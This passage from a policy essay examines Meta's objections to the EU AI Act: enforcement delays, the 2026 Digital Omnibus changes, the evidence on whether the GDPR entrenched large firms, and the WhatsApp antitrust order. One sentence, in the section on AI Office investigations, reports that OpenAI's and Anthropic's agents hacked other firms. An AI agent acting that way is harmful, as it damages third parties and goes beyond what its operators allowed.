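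Other faults of the GDPR could carry over to the AI Act. Phrases such as an "adequate level of cybersecurity" leave room for judgement, as the balancing test for legitimate interest does. A single office can also be slow. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limitation period for fines, up to a maximum of ten years. A provider could therefore wait longer for certainty than Meta did over its advertising. Deadlines, more staff and published decisions would help without removing the rules.

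The comparison with the GDPR works much better for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, because national authorities will do most of the enforcing. Meta says that some countries have designated more than ten authorities each and that a company might have to notify over 130 authorities after a cross-border incident. It also notes that these authorities need not follow a central interpretation, whereas under the GDPR the EDPB can at least settle disputes with a binding decision. Member states have also been slow to prepare. Yicai reported that only eight had told the Commission about their single contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. The high-risk rules do not apply yet, so Meta's warning is a forecast, but its experience with the GDPR makes the forecast plausible. However, these rules were not at issue in the dispute over the Code.

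### What changed in 2026

The AI half of the Digital Omnibus gave Meta only a little of what it had asked for. It postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). These are delays of sixteen and twelve months. The amendments also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Chapter V remained in place, and its enforcement began on schedule. Meta had warned in its submission that a slight easing of the burden would not be enough, and in spring 2026 it still said the simplification fell short.

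Several others had also pressed for changes, so Meta cannot take credit for all of the delay. Mistral and other European companies had asked for a two-year postponement three months before Meta's submission. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, whose report on European competitiveness was influential in Brussels, called in September 2025 for a pause on the high-risk rules and a "radical simplification" of the GDPR. He also cited research that the GDPR had raised the cost of data for EU firms by about 20% compared with American ones. Meta's submission names Germany, Sweden, Denmark, Poland and Czechia as governments that wanted simpler AI rules. The US government and CCIA, a technology trade group, had both attacked the Code. CCIA called it a "disproportionate burden" in a statement carried by IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025). The changes the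 EU adopted look more like Draghi's request than Meta's. The EU also had a practical reason for the delay, since the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready.

No public report has named Meta as the target of an AI Office investigation. In August 2026 the Commission questioned some developers of the most advanced models about security, and more than 30 companies about copyright. It did not name the companies, and Meta did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether it was one of them. The inquiries that became public in October concern OpenAI and Anthropic, after their agents hacked other firms. Both companies had signed the Code, but this did not spare them scrutiny once something had gone wrong. Meta has so far faced no visible consequences for refusing to sign.

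That could change with Meta's newer models. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, its most capable model, in September 2026 without having decided whether to publish the weights. Even if Meta publishes them, the Act's open-source exemption would not cover a model with systemic risk. If Meta offers Muse Spark in the EU, it does not get the grace period for models from before August 2025 and must already be able to show the AI Office that it complies without the Code.

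## Entrenchment: a large company's warning that rules protect large companies

Meta's remaining argument is that regulation protects large companies from small ones. Zuckerberg made it in April 2018, six weeks before the GDPR began to apply, while testifying to the US Congress about Facebook's handling of user data. According to AFP's *Key points from Facebook-Zuckerberg hearings* (2018), he warned that regulation often creates rules that a larger company "that has resources like ours, can easily comply with" but that a start-up might find harder. He was talking about regulation in general, and suggested the GDPR could serve as a rough model for American rules.

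A year later, Zuckerberg wrote in *Four Ideas to Regulate the Internet*, an article for the Washington Post, that it would be good for the internet if more countries adopted regulation such as the GDPR. He also asked lawmakers to clarify how it should apply to artificial intelligence. The article did not repeat his warning that regulation often favours dominant companies like his over start-ups.

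By 2023, Meta was directing the argument at its rivals. That October, Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. LeCun thought they were exaggerating the dangers of AI, and that the resulting rules would suppress open models and leave a few companies in control. His charge was stronger than Zuckerberg's because he alleged that his rivals were seeking this advantage deliberately, whereas rules can favour large companies without anyone intending it.

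In its October 2025 submission, Meta applied the argument to the AI Act. It wrote that the rules on general-purpose models were "likely to deter new entrants" and were a significant barrier to market entry. It added that the costs "do not scale with the size or resources of the enterprise". In a March 2026 submission, Meta (2026) cited a complaint by SMEunited, an association of small businesses, that compliance burdens its members disproportionately.

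The March submission also complains that limits on personalised advertising hurt small businesses, but those businesses are Meta's customers. A florist who can no longer target adverts precisely may well lose sales, and Meta loses revenue too. The entrenchment argument is instead about small companies that might compete with Meta, and what is good for them may be bad for Meta.

The argument succeeds only if compliance costs are largely fixed, so that they burden small companies more than large ones. The GDPR must also have had this effect in practice, and the AI Act must work the same way.

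The claim about fixed costs is plausible. A company needs legal advice and a privacy policy whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million. The GDPR spares companies with fewer than 250 employees some record-keeping, but not if they process personal data more than occasionally, as most online businesses do. Other costs grow with size, such as answering users' requests for their data, and regulators have imposed their largest fines on large companies. Whether the GDPR favors large companies on balance is an empirical question.

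### What the GDPR did to smaller companies

The most direct evidence concerns the vendors that supply websites with tools for advertising, audience measurement and similar tasks. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked which vendors more than 27,000 top websites used before and after the GDPR took effect. In the week after it took effect, websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, mostly because vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained relative share.

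This fits the entrenchment argument, but the overall effect did not last. Vendor use and concentration had returned to roughly their earlier levels by the end of 2018, although the effect persisted among advertising vendors, the category regulators were watching most closely. Facebook also had a larger share of a smaller market, so it did not necessarily earn more.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues, 2022) found a larger effect on new products, using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared as the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many of the apps that left probably had few users. The loss of new apps is more worrying because developers cannot predict which app will succeed, so launching fewer apps means fewer successful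 ones. The researchers used a model of the app market to estimate that the GDPR would reduce the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

That last figure depends on the model, since the data stop in 2019. The study also relies heavily on timing, because almost any app can have European users, which leaves no obvious group of unaffected apps for comparison. But an effect half as large would still be substantial.

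*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared European and American customers of a large cloud-computing provider. About two years after the GDPR took effect, the European companies were storing 26% less data than comparable American ones and processing 15% less. The researchers calculated that the GDPR had the same effect on these companies as a 20% rise in the cost of data. Draghi apparently quoted this figure when he called for a simpler GDPR.

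A fall in data storage can be a sign that the GDPR is working, because one of the law's purposes is to make companies keep less personal data. In a policy brief for Stanford University, Goldberg, one of the researchers on the vendor study, similarly distinguishes between websites recording less of what people do, which gives people privacy, and people doing less on those websites, which hurts the online economy. The average cost increase is also weak evidence about entrenchment, which depends on how costs differ between small and large companies.

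In its March submission, Meta also cites research by Jia and colleagues, who found that American venture capital investment in Europe fell by more than 20% after the GDPR. This finding supports the entrenchment argument indirectly, because established companies face fewer challengers if start-ups find it harder to raise money.

Of these studies, only the one on vendors measures what happened to Facebook. Janssen and colleagues counted apps but did not examine whether Facebook gained from the loss of them, and Facebook was probably not in the cloud provider's sample because it runs its own data centres. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the GDPR hurt small and new companies, but the evidence that it strengthened Facebook is limited to one line of business and mostly to 2018, before regulators turned to Facebook's own advertising.

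### Whether the AI Act works the same way

The GDPR applies to nearly every company that handles personal data, but the AI Act's compute threshold exempts most start-ups from the law's heaviest duties on model providers. Training a model that reaches the threshold typically costs several million euros or more in computing alone.

The entrenchment argument is strongest for the few challengers that can afford this. The duties might occupy thirty engineers, based on Meta's staffing estimate. At €200,000 each, they would cost €6 million a year, which is 6% of revenue for a developer that earns €100 million and 0.004% for a company that earns €150 billion. Mistral is the kind of company that might have to worry about this cost, and it asked for a delay to the Act before signing the Code.

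The Act contains some relief for small companies. Those that make high-risk systems can use simplified documentation and get free, priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products under a regulator's supervision. Article 99 also caps their fines at the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover. Small providers of general-purpose models get no such cap under Article 101. This difference is hard to justify, and extending the Article 99 rule to them would be an easy improvement.

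Most AI start-ups build on other companies' models, so it matters more to them whether the costs are passed down. Meta argues that they are, because a company that integrates someone else's model may have to document training it knows nothing about. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 largely resolve this problem. A company that modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original, and then its duties cover only the modification. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) uses far less.

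Developers have little reason to pass on a fixed cost by charging more per query, because the most profitable price does not depend on it. They are more likely to delay a model or withhold it from Europe, as Meta did with its multimodal Llama. This would put European start-ups at a serious disadvantage to American ones, but it would not entrench Meta.

Meta's own proposal could also harm small companies. A start-up that sells software for screening job applicants would struggle to meet the high-risk rules without the information that Chapter V makes model providers share. If the EU deleted Chapter V and regulated only uses, the start-up would still have to meet those rules but would lose its right to the information. Meta also asked for narrower high-risk rules and for obligations that take the provider's size into account, so the overall effect of its proposals on start-ups is uncertain.

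### Why a large company would object

Regulation can protect large companies in some ways and hurt them in others, which may be why one of the largest spends so much effort opposing it. Suppose a start-up has annual revenue of €10 million and a social media platform has €150 billion, and lawmakers are considering two rules. One requires paperwork that costs any company €2 million a year. The other bans companies from training AI on their users' posts. The ban would not affect the start-up, which has no such posts, but the platform would lose €1 billion a year.

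| Rule | Cost to the start-up | Cost to the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | €2 million (20% of revenue) | €2 million (about 0.001%) |
| Ban on training on users' posts | Nothing | €1 billion (about 0.7%) |

The paperwork rule entrenches the platform. If it drives out a rival that would have taken more than €2 million of the platform's annual profit, it raises the platform's profit overall, so the platform has reason to welcome it. The ban costs the platform 500 times as much and doesn't weaken the start-up. It may even help the start-up by making the platform's AI somewhat worse. A platform that cares only about profit would therefore accept the paperwork and fight the ban.

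The GDPR contains rules of both kinds, which may explain why Zuckerberg's attitude to it changed. In 2019 Facebook probably saw it mostly as paperwork, because the company believed its contract with users allowed it to continue targeted advertising. By the end of 2023, after regulators and the Court had rejected that legal basis and the one Facebook tried next, the law had begun to restrict the company's main business.

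The 2024 dispute over AI training was about a restriction similar to the ban in the example. If Meta had been required to get consent, it would have lost the use of much of an archive that no start-up has. Meta had an obvious reason to resist this requirement, but it could not plausibly have argued that the requirement protected large companies.

Chapter V is harder to classify. Its documentation duties resemble the paperwork rule, and by Meta's own estimates they would cost it a trivial share of its revenue. Meta therefore probably opposes the chapter more because of its other effects, such as delayed launches, evaluation by outsiders and disclosures that might help copyright owners sue. Some of these effects do more harm to companies that have more at stake.

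### Explanations of Meta's position

One possible explanation is that Meta dominates social media but is a challenger in AI models. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, placed its newest models behind Anthropic's best public model in October and level with those of OpenAI and Google on traditional benchmarks. A company that is catching up has more reason than the leaders to resent anything that slows its releases. However, Meta trained these models in a gigawatt-scale data centre (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026), and a company with such resources can afford compliance costs that might bankrupt a start-up.

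Meta has also presented itself as offering smaller developers an alternative to the leading laboratories. Zuckerberg and Ek defended open models in their article, and LeCun assumed in his accusation that regulation would suppress them. Meta no longer releases its strongest models openly. According to Constantin, the first Muse Spark, in April 2026, was closed. Muse Wonder, which Meta launched on 12 October as its most capable series, is also closed, and Meta sells it through its API and its coding product.

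Three days later Meta did publish the weights of a weaker model, Muse Spark Open. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it as free for many developers. Lambert agrees that it is the strongest American open model by some margin, but ranks it behind the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. The licence requires companies earning more than $20 million a month to negotiate separate terms, and restricts how anyone may use the model. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences with such restrictions from the AI Act's open-source exemption, so Muse Spark Open probably does not qualify.

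Start-ups still gain a good deal from this release, since few of them earn $20 million a month. But Meta can no longer argue that rules that burden its best models also burden open AI.

Another explanation is that Meta presents its own interests as concern for start-ups. The dispute over WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, supports this. In October 2025, Meta told the Commission that the AI Act would deter new entrants. That same month, it barred rival AI assistants from the interface that connects businesses to WhatsApp. The News International's *EU orders Meta to allow free WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the complaints came from the Californian developer of the assistant Poke.com, the French start-up Agentik and a Spanish rival.

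The Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December. Meta then offered access for a fee, which the Commission considered too high for competitors to sustain. On 9 June 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access while the investigation continues, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The Commission had issued only one earlier interim order under the current antitrust regulation, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

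Agence Europe reports that the order is based on a preliminary view that Meta has been dominant in consumer messaging in Europe since at least January 2023. The order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, and Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys. Meta said it would appeal. According to Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, Meta objected that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it.

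Meta is right that OpenAI hardly needs protection as a small company, but the order also helps the start-ups that complained. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission, in its full decision, rejected Meta's claims that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them. The Commission has not yet made a final decision on whether Meta broke the law. Even so, Meta created the most immediate barrier for new AI assistants trying to reach Europeans through WhatsApp, and an EU regulator removed it.

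Zuckerberg and LeCun may still believe what they say. Zuckerberg acknowledged in 2018 that his company could cope with rules that would trouble a start-up, and Meta's request that high-risk obligations reflect a provider's size would help companies much smaller than Meta. This is only modest evidence of sincerity, because the 2018 remark was also convenient to make to lawmakers considering whether to regulate Facebook. The two men could also be both sincere and self-interested, since people often come to believe arguments that suit them.

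None of these motives would make the entrenchment argument false. Johnson and colleagues' findings about website vendors do not depend on Meta's motives. Motive matters more for claims that rest on Meta's word alone, such as its estimate of the staff needed for each model release. A separate figure for a company the size of Mistral would better support the entrenchment argument.
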